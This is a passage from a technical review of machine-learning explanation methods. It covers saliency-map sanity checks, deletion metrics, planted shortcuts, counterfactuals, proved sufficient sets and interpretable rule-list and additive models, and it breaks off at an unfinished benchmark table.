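The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation close to zero after the last layer was randomized. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, so with a black baseline, bright pixels tend to stand out even if the slopes are random. A user who sees only the outline of the bird may therefore mistake the picture for evidence about the network.

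The test assumes that a faithful map for a trained network should look different from one for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this may be false for some images. When an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a faithful map might highlight it for both networks.

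In one task where a trained and an untrained network should produce different saliency maps, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant half of the image for this network, but both halves for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, therefore overstates the result when it describes Guided Backpropagation as independent of the model's parameters. But the original result still matters for ordinary images, such as a photograph of a bird, because the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

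Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have two further objections. The first concerns noise. One common measure of similarity between maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which may explain part of their success in the test.

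The other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of a VGG-16 network and found that features such as a lake surface and grass remained irrelevant. In a ResNet, where shortcuts carry signals past some layers, randomizing one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not change much either.

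The ranking of methods reversed when they instead covered the highest-scored regions with blurred patches. In this test, Guided Backpropagation identified influential regions better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

Failing the randomization test is informative when there is good reason to expect the maps to differ, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion doesn't follow, because a map of random noise would also have had low similarity.

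### Deleting and keeping the top features

Tests that change the input, like the one with blurred patches, check whether the highest-scored features affect the output. Two common scores come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models:

- **Comprehensiveness** is S(x) minus the score after deleting the top features. A large drop is good.
- **Sufficiency** is S(x) minus the score when only the top features remain. A result close to zero is good.

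In row 4, let "deleting" a feature mean setting it to 0. Deleting feature 1 changes the output from 1 to 3/2, and keeping only feature 1 leaves it at 1. Deleting feature 2 changes nothing, and keeping only feature 2 gives 3/2. Judged by the size of the change, both tests favour methods that rank feature 1 first, as the derivation does. But comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deletion, so feature 1 scores −1/2 and feature 2 scores 0, which makes feature 2 appear better.

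Deletion can also miss a feature when another feature is enough to produce the same output. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone with a job or savings, so an applicant with both would still be approved if either one were deleted. A map that names only her job therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though her job alone guarantees approval.

These tests assume that the model's response to an altered input shows how it treated the original. A photograph with grey holes, or a judgment with most of its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Krishna and colleagues describe a variant called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers delete the features an explanation ranks highest and retrain the model on the altered data. The new model has seen such deletions in training, but it may have learned to rely on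 other features, so its accuracy is better evidence about what information the data contain than about the original model.

A change in these scores can be hard to interpret. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained the language model LegalBERT on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty changed neither accuracy nor the measured disparity between groups, but it worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A control penalty that used shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The score doesn't show whether SHAP became less faithful or the model came to depend on more words and so copes less well when most are missing.

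A good sufficiency score does not prove that the top features form a sufficient set, because it is based on only one replacement for the other features, and a proof must cover every replacement. In row 4, one check is enough for a proof because feature 2 has only one other value. But if an explanation keeps five of 30 yes-or-no features, the other 25 have about 34 million possible combinations of values.

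### Planting a shortcut

In most applications, nobody knows which features the model uses. Researchers can get around this by choosing training data that leads the model to rely on a known feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with training images that showed every wolf in snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added artificial signals to images and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They used these models to test feature attributions, methods that measure a model's response to a concept chosen by people, and methods that rank the training examples behind a prediction.

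The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also suggest that a model relied on the signal when it did not. This limits what the wolf experiment shows, because snow is easy to recognise. A user who sees snow highlighted can guess what is wrong, but can't tell from a highlighted background alone that its blur is the problem.

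*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether a method can detect an unknown shortcut, and argues that some methods may succeed. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Researchers can compare explanations from a model that uses the shortcut with explanations from one that doesn't. A hospital with one diagnostic model usually has no version without the shortcut, so it needs a method whose explanations reveal the shortcut without that comparison.

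Tests that use planted shortcuts assume that these resemble natural ones. Passing such a test would show that the method can reveal that type of shortcut in that type of model. This is stronger evidence than passing the randomization test, because the researchers know the right answer. However, another model could still have a shortcut even if the method's map doesn't show one.

Developers who find a shortcut may try to remove it by training the model to produce better explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts to the training data: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. At the strongest setting, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. They then measured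 accuracy on test data in which the shortcut was no longer linked to the label.

Two of the training methods penalised the network when its saliency maps highlighted areas outside the clothing. This increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method, which trained the network on images with the background removed, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. When the researchers showed the network the shortcut and the clothing separately, this method also produced the clearest shift from the shortcut to the clothing. The shift was weaker when the shortcut was the tint, which also covers the clothing.

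The more plausible maps therefore did not reliably show whether the network had stopped using the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues also altered the images to test whether the explanations identified the features that affected the output. For the strongest background shortcut, training without backgrounds improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the shortcut, yet all six explanation methods they tried scored lower for fidelity on this test. Conversely, an explanation that highlights the coloured square can be highly faithful if the network relies on the square, in which case a developer should change the network rather than the explanation.

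### Predicting the model on related inputs

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. An observer sees an input and the model's output, then guesses the output for a similar input, once with the explanation and once without it. If the guesses are more accurate with the explanation, it contains information about the model's behaviour.

In row 4, suppose the observer takes each score to be the amount the output would fall if the feature were switched off. The results depend on which inputs the observer has to predict:

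| Input to predict | True output | Guess from the gradient | Guess from integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The gradient gives the right answer when one feature changes, and integrated gradients do when both change. If a test uses only one of these kinds of change, that choice determines which method scores better.

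Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from data sets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the questions differed in at most two features. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. The researchers divided the gain in the observers' accuracy by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 70% to 79% would count as 9/30, or 30%. On this measure, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Observers also gained more from a model's own explanation than from one written by another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight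 by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians. The results are good evidence that these explanations carry information about the models' behaviour, but a reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is misleading.

The test assumes that the observer understands the explanation and that the related inputs are the ones that matter to the user. Even a perfect result would only be evidence about the model's outputs, and two models can produce the same output for every input through different steps, as g and the tree do.

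In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) try to get closer to a classifier's steps by training an explaining system to match it under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. They record an internal value while the classifier processes one input, insert it while the classifier processes another, and train the explaining system to respond to the same substitution in the same way. The formula g should fail this kind of comparison with the tree, because the tree computes nothing corresponding to the term 2x₂ for the input (1,1).

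## Counterfactuals and sufficient conditions that can be proved

A changed input can be used to test a saliency map, and it can also be an explanation itself. For example, a lender might give the counterfactual explanation "with $10,000 more income, you would have got the loan".

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out a way to find such changes in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They search for an input x′ that is close to the real input x and has an output close to a desired output y′:

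minimise over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, d measures distance, and λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The suggested d adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is its typical distance from the median in the training data. This puts dollars and late payments on a comparable scale. Adding absolute changes instead of squared changes tends to leave most features unchanged.

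### What one run of the model proves

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on x′. If the output is y′, the run proves that the model returns y′ for that input. The run is a full-computation derivation of the output for x′, not for x. It uses no surrogate or averaging, and it works equally well for a model that nobody understands.

The proof of a counterfactual covers only one alternative input. In the earlier example, the credit score equals income in thousands of dollars minus ten times the number of late payments. If the lender approves scores of 30 or more, an applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments is rejected with a score of 20. It is true that she would be approved with an income of $50,000, and also true that she would be approved with one late payment instead of two.

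The distance measure determines which of them is closer. If the median absolute deviation is $15,000 for income and 1 for late payments, the distances are 0.67 and 1, so the program returns the change in income. If incomes vary less and their median absolute deviation is $8,000, the distances are 1.25 and 1, so the program returns the change in late payments, even though the applicant can't undo a late payment.

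An analyst can forbid changes to features such as age or past behaviour, but it is harder to make the other features change together as they would in life. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her years in her current job fall to zero. The lender ran the model on a file in which only her income was different, so the result does not prove what the model would decide after she changes jobs.

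Rudin also points out that a counterfactual gives a change that is sufficient to switch the prediction but not necessary. An applicant might qualify by reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Rudin thinks the lender should report whichever is easier for this applicant, but the lender doesn't know which is easier. People find it hard to say how hard such changes would be for them, and this may change as they try, for example if a pay rise turns out to be harder to get than they expected. She therefore doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions.

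A lender could partly meet this objection by listing several counterfactuals and letting the applicant choose, but the list still wouldn't show which parts of her file determined the decision. Running the model once on x′ also can't prove that x′ is the closest input that changes the decision, because that requires ruling out every closer input.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Claims about every input are what a sufficient set provides. Let S be a set of features. It guarantees the prediction for x if

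for every input z: if z_S = x_S, then f(z) = f(x)

S is a sufficient set if it meets this condition and no smaller set inside it does. Another sufficient set for the same prediction may still have fewer features.

Létoffé and colleagues pair this definition with a dual one, which they call a contrastive explanation. It is a set C of features whose change can alter the output:

there is an input z that agrees with x outside C, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

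Again, no proper subset of C can have this property. A contrastive set lists the features to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values and depends on a distance measure.

In row 4 of the four-row example, the only sufficient set, {1}, is also the only contrastive set. Switching feature 1 off changes the output to 3/2, while switching feature 2 off changes nothing. Switching both off also changes the output, but the pair isn't a smallest set because switching feature 1 off is enough to change it.

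This result depends on what counts as the same output. For regression models, Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. With δ = 1/2, the 3/2 in row 2 counts as the same as the 1 in row 4, and only row 1 differs. Fixing either feature at 1 is enough to exclude row 1, so there are two sufficient sets, {1} and {2}, and the only contrastive set is {1,2}. Feature 2 is therefore irrelevant only for tolerances below 1/2, which also limits the critique of SHAP based on this example.

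### How the two kinds of set are related

Rudin's lending model shows the general pattern. It denies a loan if any of these conditions holds:

- The credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade (a credit account that went wrong).
- There are at least four bad past trades.
- There is a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Suppose an applicant has a long credit history, five bad trades, a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. The number of bad trades is one sufficient set for her denial, and the recent delinquency and the high percentage together are another. To be approved, she would have to change at least one feature in each set, so the contrastive sets are {bad trades, delinquency} and {bad trades, percentage}.

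Each contrastive set shares at least one feature with each sufficient set, because changing only features outside a sufficient set can't alter the output. Conversely, if a set of features shares at least one member with every contrastive set, the features outside it don't include a whole contrastive set. Changing those outside features can't alter the output, so the set guarantees the prediction. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that "hit", or share a feature with, every contrastive set, and the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every sufficient set. Because of this hitting-set duality, a program with a complete list of one kind can compute the other without running the model again.

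### Finding a sufficient set by deletion

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe a standard procedure for neural networks, which they take from a 2019 paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a solver for a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with x on all the fixed features but gets a different prediction.
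4. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If the solver proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
5. Do the same for each of the other features.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient set. The program needs to try freeing each feature only once, because freeing more features later can't remove a counterexample it has already found.

For row 4, with no tolerance, freeing feature 1 gives the counterexample (0,1), where the output is 3/2, so feature 1 must stay fixed. Freeing feature 2 adds only (1,0), where the output is still 1, so feature 2 can be left free. With a tolerance of 1/2, the result depends on which feature the program tries first. If it tries feature 1 first, it finds no counterexample and leaves feature 1 free. Freeing feature 2 as well then gives the counterexample (0,0), so feature 2 stays fixed and the result is {2}. Trying feature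 2 first gives {1}.

A small network from Gomes and colleagues shows what the solver does when there are too many inputs to list. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Class A has the score h₁ + h₂, and class B has the score h₁ − h₂. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts A.

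If the program frees x₂, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The score for A is then at least 1.1 and the score for B is at most 1.0, so A wins for every value of x₂ and the program can leave x₂ free. Carrying ranges through the network in this way is called bound propagation. If the program frees x₁ too, a counterexample is (0.1, 0.2), where both scores are 0.3, so A no longer wins. The sufficient set is therefore x₁ = 0.7.

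Bound propagation can fail to prove a true statement. If x₁ had been 0.6, the same arithmetic would put A's score at 0.9 or more and B's at 1.0 or less. These bounds don't prove that A's score is higher, yet it always exceeds B's by 2h₂, which is at least 0.2. The ranges overlap because the arithmetic doesn't account for h₁ adding the same amount to both scores. An exact solver accounts for this but is slower.

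### Why the cost depends on the model

Checking a sufficient condition is easy for a single decision tree. The program goes through the leaves that have a different output and looks for one whose path the fixed features don't rule out, which would be a counterexample. The leaves also give the contrastive sets directly. In the four-row tree, reaching 3/2 requires changing feature 1, and reaching −1/2 requires changing both features. The second set contains the first, so only {1} is kept.

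A tree ensemble predicts by adding up the outputs of many trees or taking their vote. A counterexample has to reach one leaf in every tree, and the conditions on the paths to those leaves must be consistent with each other. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though many are contradictory. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) writes each path of each tree as a logical formula, such as "if age is under 25, this tree's output is −2", and uses a solver to search for a combination that changes the class.

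Networks made of units like h₁ and h₂ have a similar difficulty. Each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units. But 48 units have up to 2⁴⁸ patterns, about 280 trillion. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, though not always enough of them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding a sufficient set is tractable for some kinds of classifier but computationally hard for random forests and neural networks.

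Computing time can rise quickly as hidden layers are added. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports baseline times for explaining a fixed sample of predictions on a credit data set with 14 features. The explanations took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 150 seconds with three such layers, and 6,156 seconds (about 1 hour and 43 minutes) with four.

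### Recent progress on neural networks

Gomes and colleagues reduce the running time by trying bound propagation first and calling the exact solver only if it fails. When the solver is needed, the bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off, which leaves the solver fewer patterns to consider. On small images of digits with 64 features, the time for 180 explanations of a network with six layers of 12 neurons fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds, or about two seconds each. On MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, the time for a network with six layers of eight neurons fell from 459 to 126 seconds per explanation. Both methods give the same sufficient sets.

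The gain is confined to the larger networks. The new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks that Gomes and colleagues tested, including one of the three for MNIST. They describe the extra steps as a minimal overhead, but their figures don't support this. For the six-layer MNIST network, the solver used only 0.13 of the remaining 2,513 seconds, so nearly all the time went on other work.

Queiroz and colleagues split a feature's range in half and search each half separately. If neither half contains a counterexample, the whole range contains none, and one counterexample in either half is enough to keep the feature. The bounds are tighter within each half, so more units are always on or always off. Splitting three features creates eight regions. Splitting never helped on the two-layer networks. On the four-layer networks, it reduced the time by 37% on the credit data and by 40% on heart-disease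 data, but increased it by 35% on hepatitis data.

FAME, a method from Boumazouza and colleagues, handles larger networks by freeing many features at once. Features that each pass the test alone can't always be freed together. In the four-row example with a tolerance of 1/2, a program can free either feature but not both. FAME therefore computes an upper limit on how much each freed pixel could help a rival class, and keeps freeing pixels while the total stays below the predicted class's lead. It then recomputes the limits, which are now tighter, and tries to free more.

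The table compares FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier program, on MNIST and on photographs of road signs. It gives the average number of fixed features and the average time per explanation. VERIX+ uses an exact solver and can also shorten the sets that FAME produces.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
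| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME is faster in all four rows. Its explanations are smaller in only three, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. The fully connected digit network is also tiny, with two hidden layers of ten neurons.

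The most demanding test used a ResNet with two residual blocks, five convolutional layers and two linear layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The exact programs ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving 548 fixed. The paper reports a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a last attempt to free single pixels, and doesn't explain the difference. In both cases, the explanation contains more than half the image on average. No exact solver has checked these pixels, so some may be unnecessary.

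### Which inputs the guarantee covers

FAME's guarantee is also weaker than the definition of a sufficient set above, because it covers only images in which each freed pixel changes by at most 2/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for MNIST. These images would look nearly the same to a person. The result shows which pixels have to stay fixed for the prediction to stay the same under faint noise, but it doesn't show that the network would still recognise the object if the other pixels were black. Gomes and colleagues and Queiroz and colleagues let each freed feature take any value in its range, but their networks have fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

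A guarantee over the full range has the opposite problem, because it also covers inputs that could never occur. Suppose feature 1 in the four-row example records whether someone has ever had a loan, and feature 2 records whether they have repaid one. Row 2 is then impossible, because nobody can repay a loan they never had. Without row 2, feature 2 alone guarantees an output of 1, but the standard definition still counts row 2 as a counterexample. An analyst can add the rule about loans to the solver's constraints, but nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixels make a realistic photograph.

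A guarantee that holds for every combination of values, including impossible ones, also holds for the real ones. But covering the impossible combinations can force the program to fix features that no real case would require, so the explanation may be longer than it needs to be.

The usual guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. Suppose a boosted-tree model adds 2 to an applicant's score if she has a job and subtracts 2 if she doesn't. It also adds 1 if she has savings and subtracts 1 if she doesn't, and it approves scores of 0 or more. An applicant who has a job and savings gets a score of 3, which the usual conversion to a probability turns into a confidence of 95%. Her job alone guarantees approval, but without savings her score would be 1 and the confidence only 73%. Chagas and colleagues compute the lowest confidence that an explanation guarantees and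 let the user require a higher one. If the user required 90% here, the explanation would also have to include her savings. They report that standard sufficient sets often guarantee much less confidence than the model has in the case being explained, and that correcting this makes the sets only slightly larger.

### Shorter sets with weaker guarantees

A set of 548 pixels is hard to read, and so is a list of 30 entries from a credit file. One way to shorten it is to accept some exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction only with probability t, over some distribution of inputs:

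P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ t

Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a job unless the file contains one of ten fraud markers, each of which appears independently on one file in 1,000. For an approved applicant, the exact sufficient set has eleven features: the job and the absence of each marker. The job alone leads to approval with probability 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, so if t is 99%, the explanation can shrink to that one feature. Most readers would probably find the short version more useful, but it is wrong for an employed applicant whose file contains a marker.

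The probability depends on the distribution of applicants. If markers were ten times as common among some group of applicants, the job would guarantee approval for only about 90% of them, and the one-feature explanation would no longer qualify.

The deletion algorithm can also keep a feature it doesn't need, because fixing another feature may lower the probability. If the four rows are equally likely and the claim about row 4 is that the output is at most 1, then with nothing fixed the claim is true in three of the four rows, or 75%. With feature 2 fixed at 1, it is true in only one of the two remaining rows, or 50%. If t is 70% and the algorithm tries to free feature 1 first, it keeps feature 1 fixed, because fixing feature 2 alone doesn't reach t. It then frees feature 2 and stops with {1}, although the empty set already meets the requirement.

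Programs usually have to estimate these probabilities from samples. Anchors, a method from the researchers who developed LIME, looks for if-then rules that hold with high estimated probability, and Gomes and colleagues class it as a heuristic without a guarantee of correctness. The sample-based test in nuSHAP is stricter, because a single counterexample rejects a set, and it is fast even for a very complicated model. If 3,000 random inputs that match x on the chosen features include no counterexample, one can be 95% confident that the set fails for fewer than one such input in 1,000. This holds only if the analyst chose the set before drawing the sample, because a program that tries thousands of sets on the same sample will find some that pass by luck.

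### Many explanations and one computation

Even when sufficient sets are exact, whoever issues the explanation can choose among them. If a lender approves anyone who passes at least five of ten checks, an applicant who passes all ten has 252 sufficient sets of five checks each. Each set is a correct explanation, and no check appears in all of them. The deletion algorithm returns only one set, which depends on the order in which it tries the features. A lender who prefers not to mention a feature can have the algorithm try freeing it first. If the feature then drops out, the explanation is still true, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignores that feature.

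A list of fixed values can also miss the relation between inputs that determines the class. In the two-input network, class A wins whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, but the sufficient set for (0.7, 0.2) contains only x₁ = 0.7. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to be any logical formula that guarantees the class, which would include "x₁ > x₂". That formula covers many more inputs and would probably help a reader more. The paper acknowledges, though, that its formulas for realistic networks "remain large and complex", and it relies on separate methods to turn them into pictures or simpler descriptions.

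Kolárik and colleagues' method encodes the network in exact real-number arithmetic, as many solvers do, but computers run networks with rounded numbers. A proof in real numbers could therefore fail for an input where two classes are almost tied, although this matters less when the predicted class has a clear lead. Kolárik and colleagues say that sound proofs about rounded arithmetic are much harder.

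Any sufficient condition describes the function from inputs to outputs and leaves out the steps between them. The regression tree and the formula g, for example, have the same sufficient sets although they reach their outputs by different steps. In the two-input network, the condition "x₁ > x₂" proves that the output is A without mentioning h₁, which the network computes for every input and adds to both scores. The proof shows why the output had to be A, but an engineer who wants to know what the network did with the input still has to look at h₁ and h₂.

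## Models whose explanation is their own computation

An engineer who wants a model's steps as well as a guarantee can train an interpretable model that is short enough to read and use it to make the predictions. The model's computation is then also the explanation. Rudin recommends this approach for high-stakes decisions.

### A rule list for rearrest

Rudin's main example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. This is the whole model:

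1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose a 22-year-old woman has two prior offences. Rule 1 doesn't apply to her, because she is over 20. Rule 2 does, so the model predicts an arrest. These two steps are the full computation. They also give a sufficient set, her age and number of prior offences, since a man with the same age and record would get the same prediction. A reader can find counterfactuals without a program. The model would predict no arrest if she were 24 or had only one prior offence.

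The list's odd predictions are just as easy to find. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. It also predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, although rule 1 treats youth as a sign of higher risk. A defence lawyer could object to either result and point to the rule that produced it.

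CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f misclassifies example i] + λ × size(f)

The first term is the share of the n training examples that the list misclassifies, and size(f) is the number of if-then rules, which is three here. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point.

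Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems that rule out large groups of lists at once. For example, if the program has found a list with a total of 0.36 and λ is 0.01, no list with 36 or more rules can beat it, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.36. On the Broward County data, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. The certificate applies only to the training data and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee anything about future defendants.

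### The comparison with COMPAS

COMPAS uses at least 130 factors, and its formula is secret. The rule list uses age, prior offences and, in rule 1, sex. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data, though she gives no figures.

A long questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Not every error changes the score, but according to Rudin, typing errors have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions. She also notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out. Judges using the rule list could see that the seriousness of the charge is missing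 from it.

If the error rates are as similar as Rudin reports, courts in this county gain little accuracy from the extra questions. The comparison is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. A rule list that matches COMPAS may still not match a neural network. To make the broader case, Rudin relies on other studies in which interpretable methods predicted recidivism about as well as standard machine learning methods.

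### Scoring systems and additive models

A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number coefficients. Doctors use hundreds of them, most of them designed by hand. Rudin describes one that predicts arrest within three years from five terms, each worth 1 or −1 points. The algorithm behind it, RiskSLIM, chooses whole-number scores between −10 and 10 to minimise a measure of error plus a penalty for each feature it uses. With 20 features there are 21²⁰ possible sets of scores, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression is quicker, but Rudin says the results tend to be less accurate. One of her medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before they used RiskSLIM.

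An additive model is more flexible. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the readings:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f_d(x_d)

A reader derives an additive model's prediction by looking up one number per feature and adding them. This means the effect of one feature can't depend on another. In the four-row example it does, so no additive model can exactly reproduce the outputs, which are −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The additive model with the smallest total squared error is 0.5x₁ + 1.0x₂, the same formula as the linear surrogate fitted to all four rows. As a surrogate, it was an unfaithful explanation of the output of 1 for (1,1). If the analyst uses it as the model, 0.5 + 1.0 is an exact derivation of its output, 1.5, but that prediction is wrong because the correct answer is still 1.

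Rudin reports that black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models on the data from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. This is a participant's own account, but it fits what Lipton found in a FICO technical report, which said that the company trained its credit models with logistic regression partly because people could interpret them.

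### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She says that for tables of data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple classifiers after preprocessing. She also argues that comparing algorithms on a fixed data set misses part of the benefit of interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions by much more than that.

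Burkart and Huber agree that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But they add, following Lipton, that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, which can work from raw ones. Preprocessing can therefore hide some of the complexity. Even a rule with one condition is hard to follow if it uses a debt ratio smoothed over six months and divided by a regional average.

Rudin has a theoretical reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist. The *Rashomon set* for a data set contains every model whose accuracy is within some margin of the best:

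R(ε) = {h in H : error(h) ≤ lowest error + ε}

Because data are finite, many different models, together called the Rashomon set, may fit them about equally well. With 1,000 test cases and an error rate of 30%, for example, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large and its models make diverse predictions, it probably contains models that simpler functions can approximate well, and some of those simpler functions will also be in the set.

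A large set of similarly accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones, so the argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin infers that the set is large because different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. This inference is reasonable for rearrests, which nobody can predict very well, but less convincing for a task on which one kind of model clearly performs best.

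When the Rashomon set is large, the choice of model also matters more to the people being assessed. Two models that each misclassify about 30% of defendants could disagree on up to 60% of them. Rudin considers this variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. But a defendant might reasonably ask why they chose a model that counted against her if another would not have.

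### Benchmarks on tables of data

Rudin complains that published comparisons exaggerate differences because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It compares 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets selected by hand from 1,053, and tries most of the models with 200 random settings as well as the default. The 16 include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is a black box in Rudin's sense.

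The benchmark uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared the same two kinds of model by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Comparison | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
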